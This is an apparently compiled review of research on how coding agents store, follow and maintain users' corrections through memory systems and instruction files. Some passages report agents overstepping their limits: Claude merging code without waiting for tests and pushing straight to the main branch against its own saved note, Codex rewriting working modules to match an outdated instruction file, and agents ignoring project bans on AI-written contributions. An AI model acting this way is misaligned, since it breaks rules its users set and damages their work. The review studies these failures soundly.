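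At the end, the agent had to choose the right setting in new situations. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over the four models, agents with no memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Agents with a memory file that was always in the context window reached 59.2%. The other three memory systems made practically no difference: Mem0 and a similar system called MemOS both scored 50.0%, and a simple search over old messages scored 49.9%.

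Li and colleagues examined what the models had received before choosing. Only 7 of 334 inputs contained a preference that applied with the three search-based systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the memory file. In the two cases the researchers traced in detail, every store contained the preference. In one of them, the user had objected to an unrequested reminder, and the simple search retrieved the reminder but not the objection.

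Systems that search by similarity are prone to this failure. A request to fix the login page resembles earlier work on the login page much more than it resembles a complaint about leftover files. Corrections about conduct apply across many topics, so searching by topic is a bad way to find them. They are probably safer in something the harness always loads, such as an instruction file or the index of Claude Code's auto memory.

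Feng, Ma and Chersoni's *Know It, Act on It* (2026) seems at first to contradict this, because Mem0 helped a great deal in their experiment. They asked the agent whether it remembered a preference, such as the user's seasonal allergy, and separately gave it a task the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. With the whole history in its context window, GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% of the preferences it could recall, compared with 54.6% when it used Mem0.

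The two results are compatible if the kind of preference matters. A picnic and a pollen allergy are related closely enough that a search for one can find the other. Feng and colleagues also ran all their memory systems on GPT-4o-mini, an old, weak model with plenty of room to improve. Their best performer, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history and no separate memory system, acted on about two-thirds of what it remembered. Agents were worst at using preferences related to health and therapy, where a failure could do real harm.

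Leaving a correction in a long conversation history is a poor substitute for storing it. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. The models followed preferences less well as the history grew and as the user's wording became less direct. They tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen3 models. These results support turning a complaint such as "ugh, these logs again" into a short, explicit rule while the agent still has the context to understand it.

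### Delivered, but not used

Even perfect retrieval would not guarantee that an agent follows a correction. In another condition, Li and colleagues told the agent the correct setting. The models then selected it almost every time, but their replies did not always follow it. Five settings were especially hard, including terse replies, hidden reasoning and offering few alternatives. When the agent had selected one of these correctly, its behaviour matched the setting in only 60% of cases, against 95% for the other 25 settings. In one example, the model selected the hidden-reasoning setting but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

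The gap between having access to a stored rule and following it varies with the rule. The hard settings go against the way these models normally write or ask questions, so a stored "Keep it short" is probably harder for an agent to follow than it looks. A rule to delete debug files adds one step at the end, which an agent may forget but can follow without working against a habit in every sentence.

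Coding agents also leave many memories unused. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs with three memory systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A model acting as judge traced each memory from its arrival to what the agent did next. Most memories were irrelevant to the task, and agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. The share of problems solved with memory was within 0.4 percentage points of the share solved without it.

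These memories contained lessons about programming problems, not users' corrections, so the result is weaker evidence against storing corrections than it looks. An agent can ignore a hint about a bug because it has already found the bug. In two of the three systems, when a memory was delivered, it usually repeated something the agent could already see. But nothing in the code would lead the agent to a user's rule about debug files.

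Xu and colleagues also found that when agents did act on a memory, it helped far more often than it misled them. But 23.2% of the runs in which a memory helped still failed. Task success is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent followed a stored lesson, because a memory system can change much of what the agent does without improving its success rate.

In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), agents with memory improved over 20 sessions relative to agents without it. The agents ran on the small models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b.

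### Followed in the wrong place

Agents too often ignore what is stored, but they can also rely on it too much. Li and colleagues' memory file, the only store that helped in their test, made agents worse at keeping work and personal life separate. When a user wanted different behaviour in the two settings, agents with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, while agents with no memory did so 21.8% of the time. One user asked, in a personal session, to handle one task at a time. The file listed this under a general heading, and three of the four models then applied it at work, where the user wanted something else.

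*MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports similar cases from programming. It examined failed runs with five memory systems and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Agents applied an old solution to the wrong component, or extended it beyond what the task needed. Some kept following it after evidence contradicted it. These errors often occurred even when the agent had already found the right files.

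Agents are also slow to drop a preference that has changed. All 25 frontier models in *HorizonBench* (2026) chose the user's old preference more often than random errors would explain. That test is harder than following most corrections, because the model has to infer the new preference from an event in the user's life instead of being told something like "from now on, keep the logs." Li and colleagues' memory file helped, but agents using it still chose correctly both before and after a change in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory.

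A test that only counts how often agents obey a rule would miss all of this. For example, an agent that deleted every log file it found would score perfectly on the debug-file rule.

### Results from real developers

Nearly all of these experiments use invented users, but Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, started from 206 recorded sessions by 13 real developers. For each developer, a model wrote a skill that captured how the person liked to work, keeping a rule only if at least two separate sessions supported it. The researchers then replayed the developer's other tasks with and without the skill. One model stood in for the developer, and another graded the work out of 100.

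The skills helped a little. They raised the average score in six of eight pairings of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which varied in role and reasoning effort, but only one improvement was statistically significant. The simulated developer had to follow up less often in four pairings and more often in the other four. If the skills had captured what the developers had to keep repeating, follow-ups should have fallen more consistently.

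Huang and colleagues then gave agents a different developer's skill. GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort averaged 65.3 with no skill, 67.6 with the developer's own skill and 67.8 with a random colleague's. It scored highest, at 68.4, with a generic skill based on everyone's sessions. Most of the benefit evidently came from general good practice rather than the individual's corrections.

The exception was people who had done similar work before. On tasks with at least six related earlier sessions, the personal skill scored about 10 points above no skill and almost 9 points above another developer's skill. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 12 such tasks, but it makes sense that corrections help most when the same kind of work comes up again.

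*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports the strongest evidence from everyday use. It describes A/B tests, which here compared users who had the memory feature with users who didn't. Developers merged 90% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that Copilot's coding agent made with memory and 83% of those it made without. Feedback on Copilot's review comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. GitHub calculated that either difference would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times, but it did not publish the group sizes or name the models.

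A seven-point rise in merged work is a substantial practical gain, but the tests mostly concern knowledge about repositories. They predate Copilot's user preferences, so the memories were facts that agents found in the code, such as a version number that has to match in three files. The agent was supposed to check the lines a memory cited before relying on it.

An agent can confirm such a fact by opening the three files, but it has no similar way to confirm that a user still dislikes debug files. According to GitHub, the memories in Copilot's public preview also expired after 28 days, which is sensible for facts about changing code but would force a user to repeat many corrections every month. The A/B tests show that memory can improve an agent's work in ordinary use, but not whether users had to correct Copilot less often.

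### Two users of Claude Code

In *Memory Isn't Learning* (2026), Christopher Meiklejohn, a developer who builds an app with Claude, describes stored lessons failing. In one episode, a feature that should have marked concerts as live did nothing for its first 24 hours. The emergency fixes went straight into the main copy of the code, without review or automated tests. After the same bug returned the next day, Meiklejohn added a rule to CLAUDE.md telling Claude to verify how code behaves when it runs, not just whether it looks correct.

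Later, users found that tapping an album in the search results did nothing. The change responsible had never been tested in a real browser, and Meiklejohn saw it as the same failure again. While fixing it, Claude merged code without waiting for the tests, then pushed another change directly to the main copy. It apologised and saved a note never to do that. By then his CLAUDE.md was over 500 lines long, and by his count Claude's memory had prevented no mistakes.

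His story involves more than the access–compliance gap. He says that after the first incident Claude had saved no lesson about skipping the tests, so it had none to follow. The order of events is also unclear. He writes that Claude saved the note about the main copy and then violated that note in the same session, but his detailed account puts the push before the note. Having 500 lines of rules may well have been part of the problem too.

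*Current state of my Claude Code memory files* (2026) describes another user's better experience. This user would ask Claude to combine its commits before opening a pull request, then get three messy ones again two days later. Since auto memory arrived, Claude has saved such requests as feedback notes, and "more often than not" it gets them right on the next run.

These are two people's impressions, and neither kept a count, but they needn't conflict. An agent that follows a saved rule more often than not will spare its user many small arguments about commits. That rate would be alarming for a rule against skipping tests on a live app, where a single lapse can break the app for everyone.

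## What do stored rules cost, and how are they kept up to date?

The text of a rule costs almost nothing. "Delete the debug files you created during the task" is about ten tokens, so a model can read it in every session for a fraction of a cent. But a rule can make the agent do extra work, and a long list makes each rule easier to miss. Someone also has to update or remove rules that go out of date.

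### What instruction files add to the bill

The best evidence on cost comes from Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular Python projects, and 138 tasks in CTXBench, a benchmark the researchers built from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers keep an instruction file. Each agent worked without an instruction file and with one generated by its own set-up command. On CTXBench, it also worked with the developers' file.

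| Tasks | Instruction file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | −0.5 points | +20% |
| CTXBench | Generated | −2 points | +23% |
| CTXBench | Written by developers | +2.4 points | About +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant, but all the cost increases are. The success rate was about four points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, a difference that is barely significant. The developers' files raised the average cost of a CTXBench task in Claude Code from $1.15 to $1.30.

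The agents cost more with a file because they ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. The length of the file made no clear difference. When the researchers cut the section on testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBench fell by about a fifth, with no significant change in success.

The generated files mostly repeated what the agents could find elsewhere. Nearly all the files from three of the four models included a project overview, but agents with a file didn't reach the relevant code any sooner. The generated files helped only after the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, and then by 2.7 points on average. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting instruction files to what the project doesn't already document, such as unusual conventions. A user's correction usually contains this kind of information.

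This study counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, so the flat success rates are weak evidence against storing corrections.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted those and two more. Each agent tried each task three times with no project guidance, three times with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, and three times with a set of wiki pages to consult when needed, for 288 scored runs in all. Claude solved the task in 53.3% of its runs without guidance and 55.6% with either kind. Codex did so in 58.8% without guidance, 56.9% with AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the wiki.

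The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference. His inspection of the near misses is more informative, because the agent lacked skill that no line in AGENTS.md would have supplied. In one near miss, it built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it understood a rule about validators from the code but wired up the check incorrectly.

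Khatri also found a case where a file saved time. One project's AGENTS.md contained a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and a run took about 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, it makes sense that the time an instruction adds or saves depends on its content. A rule to run every test before each commit could add many minutes to a session, while a rule to delete debug files adds a couple of short commands at the end.

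Content may also explain why Lulla and colleagues, whose study Khatri discusses, found that AGENTS.md files made agents faster. Khatri suggests that the two earlier studies disagreed because they tested different families of agent. He describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as Claude-based, but only one of their four pairs was.

### Why agents can follow a file well and still break a user's rules

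Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that agents follow instruction files well, whereas TellOnce's diagnostic showed an access–compliance gap, with agents failing 45% of checks even when every rule was in context. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things on different kinds of instruction.

Gloaguen and colleagues counted tool calls and found that agents used `uv`, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The instruction clearly had a strong effect, but the average doesn't measure the share of tasks in which agents followed it. An agent that used `uv` four times in two tasks out of five and ignored it in the rest would also average 1.6. The instruction was also easy to follow, because an agent that needs a package has to install it somehow and the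 file only settles which program to use.

Zhou and colleagues instead checked the finished work, and only for preferences the user had needed to repeat. Some of these, like cleaning up, require a step that the coding task doesn't need, after the agent has otherwise finished.

Each measure also misses things that the other would catch. A count of tool calls won't reveal a leftover log. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) explains that a check on the finished work can't show whether the agent obeyed an instruction to read each file individually, because reading them that way leaves no trace in the final text.

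Other studies support the idea that the kind of rule matters. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code and Codex instruction files that no longer matched the project. For example, a file might still contain "Use print() for progress messages" after the team had moved to a logging library. The agents followed the file in about 90% of their choices, even though the existing code did something else. Like the choice of package manager, these were choices between two ways of doing necessary work.

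At the other extreme, agents almost never followed rules that required them to stop. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested four agents on open-source projects' rules about AI-written contributions. Rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, had mixed success, but rules that required the agent to refuse the work or hand it over had none. This was partly because agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But even when the researchers quoted the ban on AI contributions directly to the agents, three of the four never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in at most 10% of runs. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with the disclosure rule 77% of the time when it was quoted.

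Agents therefore seem to follow a rule most reliably when it tells them how to do something they were already going to do, less reliably when it adds a step, and hardly ever when it prevents them from finishing the task. This ordering is a hypothesis, because no single study has measured all three kinds of rule with the same models. It would put the debug-file rule in the middle. ContextCov, a system that turns AGENTS.md rules into checks, also produced a middling figure. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 67.0% compliance when the rules were only in the prompt.

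### How rules crowd each other out

As a collection of rules grows, picking out the ones that apply to a task becomes harder. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks while expanding TellOnce's library from 47 rules to 497. Recall, the share of applicable rules that the system selected, fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. Precision, the share of selected rules that applied, fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

That is a fairly gentle decline for a tenfold increase. But with 497 rules, if five apply to a task, on average one of them would not reach the agent. The user would see only the leftover debug files and would naturally assume that the agent had received the rule and ignored it.

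Loading every rule avoids this problem, but the model then has to keep track of them all. The effect is small for short lists. In TellOnce's revised experiments, agents given only the selected rules had violation rates 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points lower than agents given the whole library.

Models have more trouble following longer lists of rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules at once and varied the list's format and its position in the prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that by 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of format or position.

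A model can produce this result and still follow most of its rules. If it follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 80, that is less than 2%, although the model still follows 76 of the 80 rules on average. A user with 80 rules should therefore expect nearly every answer to break at least one of them, but usually only a few.

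Agents also follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored 5,993 reports from a 2025 benchmark in which 24 model configurations had to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords. Every configuration included at least 92% of the keywords when there were ten, but the share ranged from 7% to 69% when there were 500. Newer models probably do better, and few users will have 500 rules.

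Rules can also interfere with each other when there are far fewer of them. For example, a length limit competes with a demand for citations. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) combined up to 20 instructions from six categories and found that models satisfied fewer of them as the number of instructions grew, with no error to show which ones they had dropped. It also tested having a model rewrite the list once to merge duplicates and note which rule takes priority when two conflict. How much this helps depends on the model's capability.

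*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) seems to contradict the keyword tests. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the instruction file's length, its order and conflicts within it had no detectable effect on compliance. The results probably differ because every instruction in the keyword tests applied to the same answer, whereas most of a long file is irrelevant at any given moment in a coding session. The number of rules that apply at once probably matters more than the number of lines. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, saying that longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's result doesn't support that reason, but a short file is still easier for people to keep correct.

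In an exploratory analysis, McMillan found that agents became less likely to comply as they wrote more functions in a session. This is a problem for a clean-up rule, which applies at the end of the session.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

Instruction files mostly grow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced individual instructions through the history of files in 1,867 repositories. As Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) notes in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, the average file in that study more than tripled in length over its lifetime, and the older an instruction was, the less likely people were to delete it. This is understandable, because deleting an old rule risks bringing back a fault that the person deleting it may never have seen, while keeping it does no visible harm.

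Often only one person knows why a rule is there. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that, in the edit histories it examined, the main author of a CLAUDE.md file made 91% of the changes on average. It also found that when a project has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, the two usually cover nearly the same topics under different headings. A user who changes the debug-file rule in one file can easily leave the old version in the other.

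An outdated rule can lead an agent to break working code. In Xu and Wu's experiment, besides writing new code in the old style, Codex rewrote existing modules to match the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to trust the existing code over any documentation that contradicts it. The agents' choices then matched the code 91.4% of the time, up from 4.2%, and neither agent rewrote existing modules. The sentence works even if nobody has noticed that the documentation is out of date. However, it could undo a correction meant to change how the code is written. If a user has just told the agent to stop using print statements in a project full of them, an agent that follows the existing code would keep using them.

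Rules can become unnecessary without becoming wrong. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi spent six weeks recording the failures of the agents that maintained his personal records. Whenever a mistake seemed likely to recur, he added a written rule or an automatic check. He later replayed five of the failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fix. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of them the old failure did not occur even without the fix. Only an outdated count in the documentation came back, and the check for it worked every time.

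These results are only suggestive, because they come from three runs per condition in one person's repository. But they fit common sense, since a rule written for one model may correct a habit that the next model doesn't have. One way to check the debug-file rule is to run a few typical tasks without it in a copy of the project whenever the model changes, and delete the rule if no debug files appear.

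### Merging a new correction with an old rule

Suppose the agent has a rule to delete its debug files, and the user says, "From now on, keep the crash logs." If the agent adds this as a new rule, later sessions will receive two instructions that partly conflict. It would be better to revise the old rule to exclude crash logs.

TellOnce keeps its rules up to date by comparing each new correction with the existing ones. It can keep, revise, replace or split a rule, add a new one, put off the decision, or reject the change. An exception stays attached to the rule it limits. The user's own words must support every change, and TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it.

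Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 16 corrections from the logs of three real users. TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, but it also identified the right old rule in only 13 of them, mostly because several existing rules were closely related. With libraries of up to 497 rules, it chose the right kind of update in 13 to 15 cases. These are good results, but 16 cases is a small sample, and a mistaken merge can be worse than a duplicate. If the system attached "keep the crash logs" to a rule about what to include in a commit, the agent would continue deleting the logs and might start committing them.

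Removing rules only on request protects users from losing corrections they still want, but it also lets rules pile up, because few people think to tell an agent when they stop caring about something.

### Checking, expiry and removal

GitHub Copilot decides which memories to keep based on their evidence and age. According to GitHub, before the agent relies on a stored fact about a repository, it reads the lines of code cited for that fact in the current version of the project. If the code contradicts the memory or the lines no longer exist, Copilot prompts the agent to save a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent can save it again, which renews its date.

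GitHub tested this by planting false memories with citations to irrelevant or missing code. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it doesn't give the number of cases. The test was also fairly easy, since every planted memory contradicted something in the project.

Personal preferences are harder to check. According to GitHub's documentation, the citations for a preference may include quotations from the user, and Copilot uses its best judgement to confirm that the preference still applies.

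The 28-day expiry that GitHub announced in January 2026 now applies only to unused entries, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses an entry. This is a clear improvement for corrections, because a preference that comes up every week can now last indefinitely, though one about quarterly release notes would probably expire before the next release.

Users can also delete entries. Microsoft explains that when a user asks the agent to forget a cloud memory, the agent only downvotes it, so the user has to open the memory settings on GitHub to delete it permanently. Deleting a repository fact removes it for everyone who uses memory in that repository.

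Claude Code has no such expiry for instruction files, but it can review them. When a user runs `/doctor prompt-audit`, Claude looks for contradictions between files, mentions of missing files or commands, and advice aimed at earlier models. It proposes edits and changes nothing until the user agrees. By default, the audit covers instruction files, rules, skills and several other kinds of configuration. Anthropic's list of what it covers doesn't include auto memory, so a lesson about debug files stored there may need a separate review through `/memory`.

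Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study gives some idea of how much a review like this might catch. He ran his own monthly audit, a different tool, on a copy of his repository with 47 known outdated statements and 20 planted errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known statements per run on average, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. The real rate may be lower, because an earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47, and those may be easier for an AI to find. An audit's findings are therefore worth acting on, but files can still contain outdated statements when it reports none. An audit also can't detect a change in a user's taste unless the user has left some sign of it.

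### What repeated rewriting does to notes

Merging and tidying usually mean that a model rewrites its own notes, and over many rounds this can ruin them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that worked through everyday app tasks and rewrote all its notes after each one. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

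The proposed remedy, ACE, keeps notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes small additions and ordinary software merges them, so one bad update can't erase everything. ACE outperformed the alternatives by 10.6% on average on agent tasks.

Later work suggests that separate entries reduce the problem without solving it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested seven memory systems, including ACE and Mem0. As updates accumulated, each system's performance fell from its peak in at least one setting. In their clearest experiment, they used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. It then solved about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes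 on all the puzzles in one pass, it still solved every one.

They also restricted what the model could do at each update:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing notes | 43.2% |
| Adding notes only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting notes, but not editing them | 64.0% |
| Adding notes only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the original records instead of notes | 76.6% |

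Zhang, Lin and colleagues single out rewriting as the most damaging step, but in their results the influence of old notes on new ones seems to do at least as much harm. Hiding the old notes added 20 points, while forbidding rewriting added about seven. Deleting whole notes also helped. When Claude Code's memory index grows too long and the model has to shorten it, dropping an obsolete line is therefore probably safer than condensing ten lines into five.

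These notes were lessons about puzzles and tasks, whereas a user's correction is usually short enough to need little condensing. But the researchers describe one failure that could easily affect corrections too. As a model generalises its notes, it tends to drop the conditions for when a lesson applies. "Delete the debug files you created during the task" might become "remove debug files" and then "keep the workspace tidy", and an agent following that last version could delete a colleague's logs.

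Keeping the user's original message next to the rule is a simple safeguard. TellOnce stores the supporting feedback with each rule, and Copilot can store quotations with its preferences. An agent about to revise "keep the workspace tidy" can then reread "You left debug files again" and see how much narrower the complaint was.

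## Which corrections are meant to last?

An agent that receives a correction has to work out how long the user wants the new behaviour to last and where it should apply. Users often specify only one of these. "From now on, be more detailed" applies beyond the current task, but the user might mean every conversation or only those about the current project. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" specifies where the rule applies but not how long, though most people would take it to last as long as the project does. "Be detailed this time" specifies both, since it applies only to the current task.

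It is often unclear whether a correction is meant to last. A user who types only "too short" might dislike one answer or a month of answers. The agent has to look for other evidence, such as a reason the user gave, an earlier complaint or something in the project.

### Temporary exceptions

Phrases such as "this time", "for now" and "just for the demo" mark a temporary exception, while "from now on", "always" and "never" usually mark a lasting request. But "You always leave a mess" describes what the agent has done, and a user who types "never touch that file" may only be worried that a colleague is editing it this afternoon.

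Suppose an agent has a stored rule to keep answers short, and the user says "be detailed this time" when asking about a database design. The request should override the rule for now but leave it in place, so TellOnce (Zhou et al.) gives the agent its rules and a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. "This time" is a little vague, though. A follow-up question about the same database probably deserves detail too, but a new session about something else does not.

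Repeated exceptions can also show that a rule needs changing. If the user asks for detail "this time" in five separate sessions about databases, the rule about short answers probably needs a condition. But none of the five messages contains a request for a lasting change, so an agent that judges each message by its wording will never notice the pattern. TellOnce would probably miss it too, because it consults only the current session's history when it interprets a message.

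### Reasons and the project

The reason a user gives for a correction often shows how long it should last, even when the instruction itself doesn't. "Don't add dependencies, the security review is on Friday" probably stops applying after the review, while "don't add dependencies, this has to fit on a tiny device" applies for as long as the code has to fit on that device. If the agent stores the reason with the rule, anyone who reads it in six months can tell whether the rule still matters.

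Knowing the reason for a correction also helps an agent handle cases the user never mentioned. *Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes*, a blog post by a developer, describes an end-of-session review in which the agent considers whether each correction generalises, what its scope is and whether there is a reason behind it. "Change this sentence" doesn't generalise, but a request to keep text meant for copying out of blockquotes does. The reason for that request is that the ">" at the start of each line gets copied too, and the user has to delete it by hand. An agent that knows this can work out that line numbers would cause the same trouble, and that a blockquote is fine in a report the user will only read.

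The same developer sorts rules by what they affect. A ban on em dashes concerns his own writing style, so it goes into a personal memory. A rule to search every page of Gmail results goes into the skill for sorting his inbox, and a rule to include clickable links goes into the project's configuration because every skill produces output. He considers this sorting more important than getting the rule itself right. This is one person's experience and he gives no counts, but it matches the trouble that misplaced rules cause elsewhere.

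When the user gives no reason for a correction, the project can help show how widely it applies. If someone says "use tabs" in a project where every other file uses tabs, the correction probably reflects a team convention. If the other files all use spaces, the user may want an exception for this file or may be planning to change the whole project. As a rough guess, a correction about conversation, such as "stop explaining every change", applies wherever this user works, while a correction about code, such as "put the tests next to the code", applies to the current project and may be wrong in the next one.

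### How TellOnce decides what to save

Zhou and colleagues have built these judgements into a procedure with several steps, each carried out by a language model:

1. *Detect a signal.* The model reads the new message alone and decides whether it might contain a lesson. When in doubt, it treats the message as a possible lesson, because later steps can still reject it. If it finds nothing, the stored rules stay as they are.
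2. *Read the context.* The model reads recent messages from the same session, roughly the last 10,000 characters, to find out what the user is referring to.
3. *Interpret the correction.* It notes what the user rejects, what the user still accepts and what reusable behaviour this might imply, with exact quotations from the user's message.
4. *Resolve it.* It compares this interpretation with the user's original words and the existing rules. If a reference is still unclear, the system retrieves up to five passages from the session and tries once more. If the behaviour or its scope remains uncertain, it saves no lasting rule.

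In the debug-file example, "again" and "before stopping" should be enough for the first step. The context shows which files "them" refers to. The user may object to leftover debug files but not to the agent creating them while it looks for a fault. The agent could easily leave that second part out of the rule, and the rule could then stop it from debugging properly.

In the second step, the context can clarify the user's words but can't add a requirement. Suppose the agent writes, "From now on I'll keep all scratch files outside the project," and the user replies, "Fine, but clean up." Without this restriction, the agent's suggestion could be stored as the user's demand.

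An ordinary request, such as "refactor this file", creates no rule, and neither does a constraint that the user has limited to one task.

### The 192-instruction test

Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions. They took 24 behaviours that recurred in users' correction logs and phrased each one in eight ways. The phrasing determined whether the instruction should last, where it applied and whether the user had made its trigger clear.

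| Kind of instruction | Number | Correct decision | Times correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to last | 120 | Save | 113 |
| For the current task only | 48 | Reject | 48 |
| Reusable, but with an unclear trigger | 24 | Defer | 24 |

An instruction of the third kind might be "when it gets risky, check with me first". The user evidently wants the agent to make this a habit, but the agent can't tell what counts as risky.

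All seven of TellOnce's errors on this test were therefore failures to save. Each would have made a user repeat a correction, but no passing remark became a permanent rule. TellOnce was less reliable at writing rules than at deciding when to save them. Two judges agreed that the behaviour, scope and trigger were all faithful to the instruction in 105 of the 120 lasting cases, so at least eight of the 113 saved instructions produced a rule that was wrong in some way.

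Accuracy depends partly on the model. Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompts on three models and counted how often each got the whole decision right, including the scope and trigger. Gemma 4 31B was right in 175 of 192 cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 173, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, in 160. Haiku deferred only 18 of the 24 instructions with an unclear trigger. In the other six cases, it either saved a rule or discarded the lesson. A harness that uses a small model for memory work to save money will probably make more mistakes of this kind.

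These scores are impressive, but the test is easier than real life because the researchers controlled the framing of every instruction, and that framing determined the right answer. The test therefore measures how well a model recognizes a signal in the wording. A model could score perfectly on all 192 instructions and still fail to handle "You left debug files again", which has no such framing.

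The mixture of instructions is also unusual, because five of every eight were supposed to last. Finding no unwanted rules in 72 opportunities is compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. If a user made 1,000 corrections and meant only 100 of them to last, the system would save about 94 of those. At a 4% error rate, it would also save 36 of the other 900, so more than a quarter of the stored rules would be unwanted.

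### After the first correction or the second?

The strongest advice to make corrections last comes from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In a thread of tips in January 2026, he recommended ending every correction with "Update your CLAUDE.md so you don't make that mistake again." Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* repeats this and adds an example from code review, in which a reviewer asks for a string literal instead of an enum (a fixed set of named values) and, in the same comment, tells Claude to add a rule never to use enums.

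There is a good case for saving a correction early. The user can see the mistake and knows exactly what is wrong, but a week later they may have forgotten. One line takes up very little space, and if the file is shared, the whole team benefits. Cherny also tells users to edit the file "ruthlessly" over time, so he doesn't expect every rule to survive.

However, his advice is for users. Someone who types that extra sentence has already decided that the correction should last, so the agent doesn't have to infer anything. The advice doesn't justify an agent saving every correction on its own, which would include one-off requests such as "be detailed this time".

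Cherny has since told a Y Combinator audience, as quoted in Charlie Hills's newsletter, to delete their CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks every six months and see what the model does. Regular deletion fits well with saving freely, at least for rules that make up for a model's weaknesses. It is poor advice for personal preferences, because even a more capable model would still have to be told that this user dislikes leftover debug files.

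Anthropic's documentation sets a higher bar for CLAUDE.md by waiting until the user has to make the same correction a second time. The second complaint is strong evidence of a lasting preference, because users seldom repeat a passing wish but bring up a real preference whenever the agent violates it. Huang and colleagues set a similar threshold for their developers' skills.

An agent that saved nothing after the first complaint has to rely on the user to point out the repetition. The two complaints may also look different. If one is about a log file in the main folder and the other is about a print statement in `src`, only an agent that has already generalised a little will see them as the same complaint. Two complaints in one session are weaker evidence than two in separate sessions, because both may concern the same unfinished fix.

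A repeated correction may not need a new rule. *Turn feedback into guidance*, a developer's note for coding agents, recommends first checking whether the existing guidance was missing, unclear, never loaded or ignored. As a flexible threshold, it suggests saving a correction if it applies beyond the current line, if it has come up before, or if leaving it out would probably add review time later. It also advises looking for counterexamples before applying one correction to all work.

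TellOnce's threshold for treating a correction as lasting depends on what the user says. A clearly stated general rule, such as "in this project, do not add new dependencies", counts the first time, because the user has no reason to expect to repeat it. This seems right, since the instruction was already clear.

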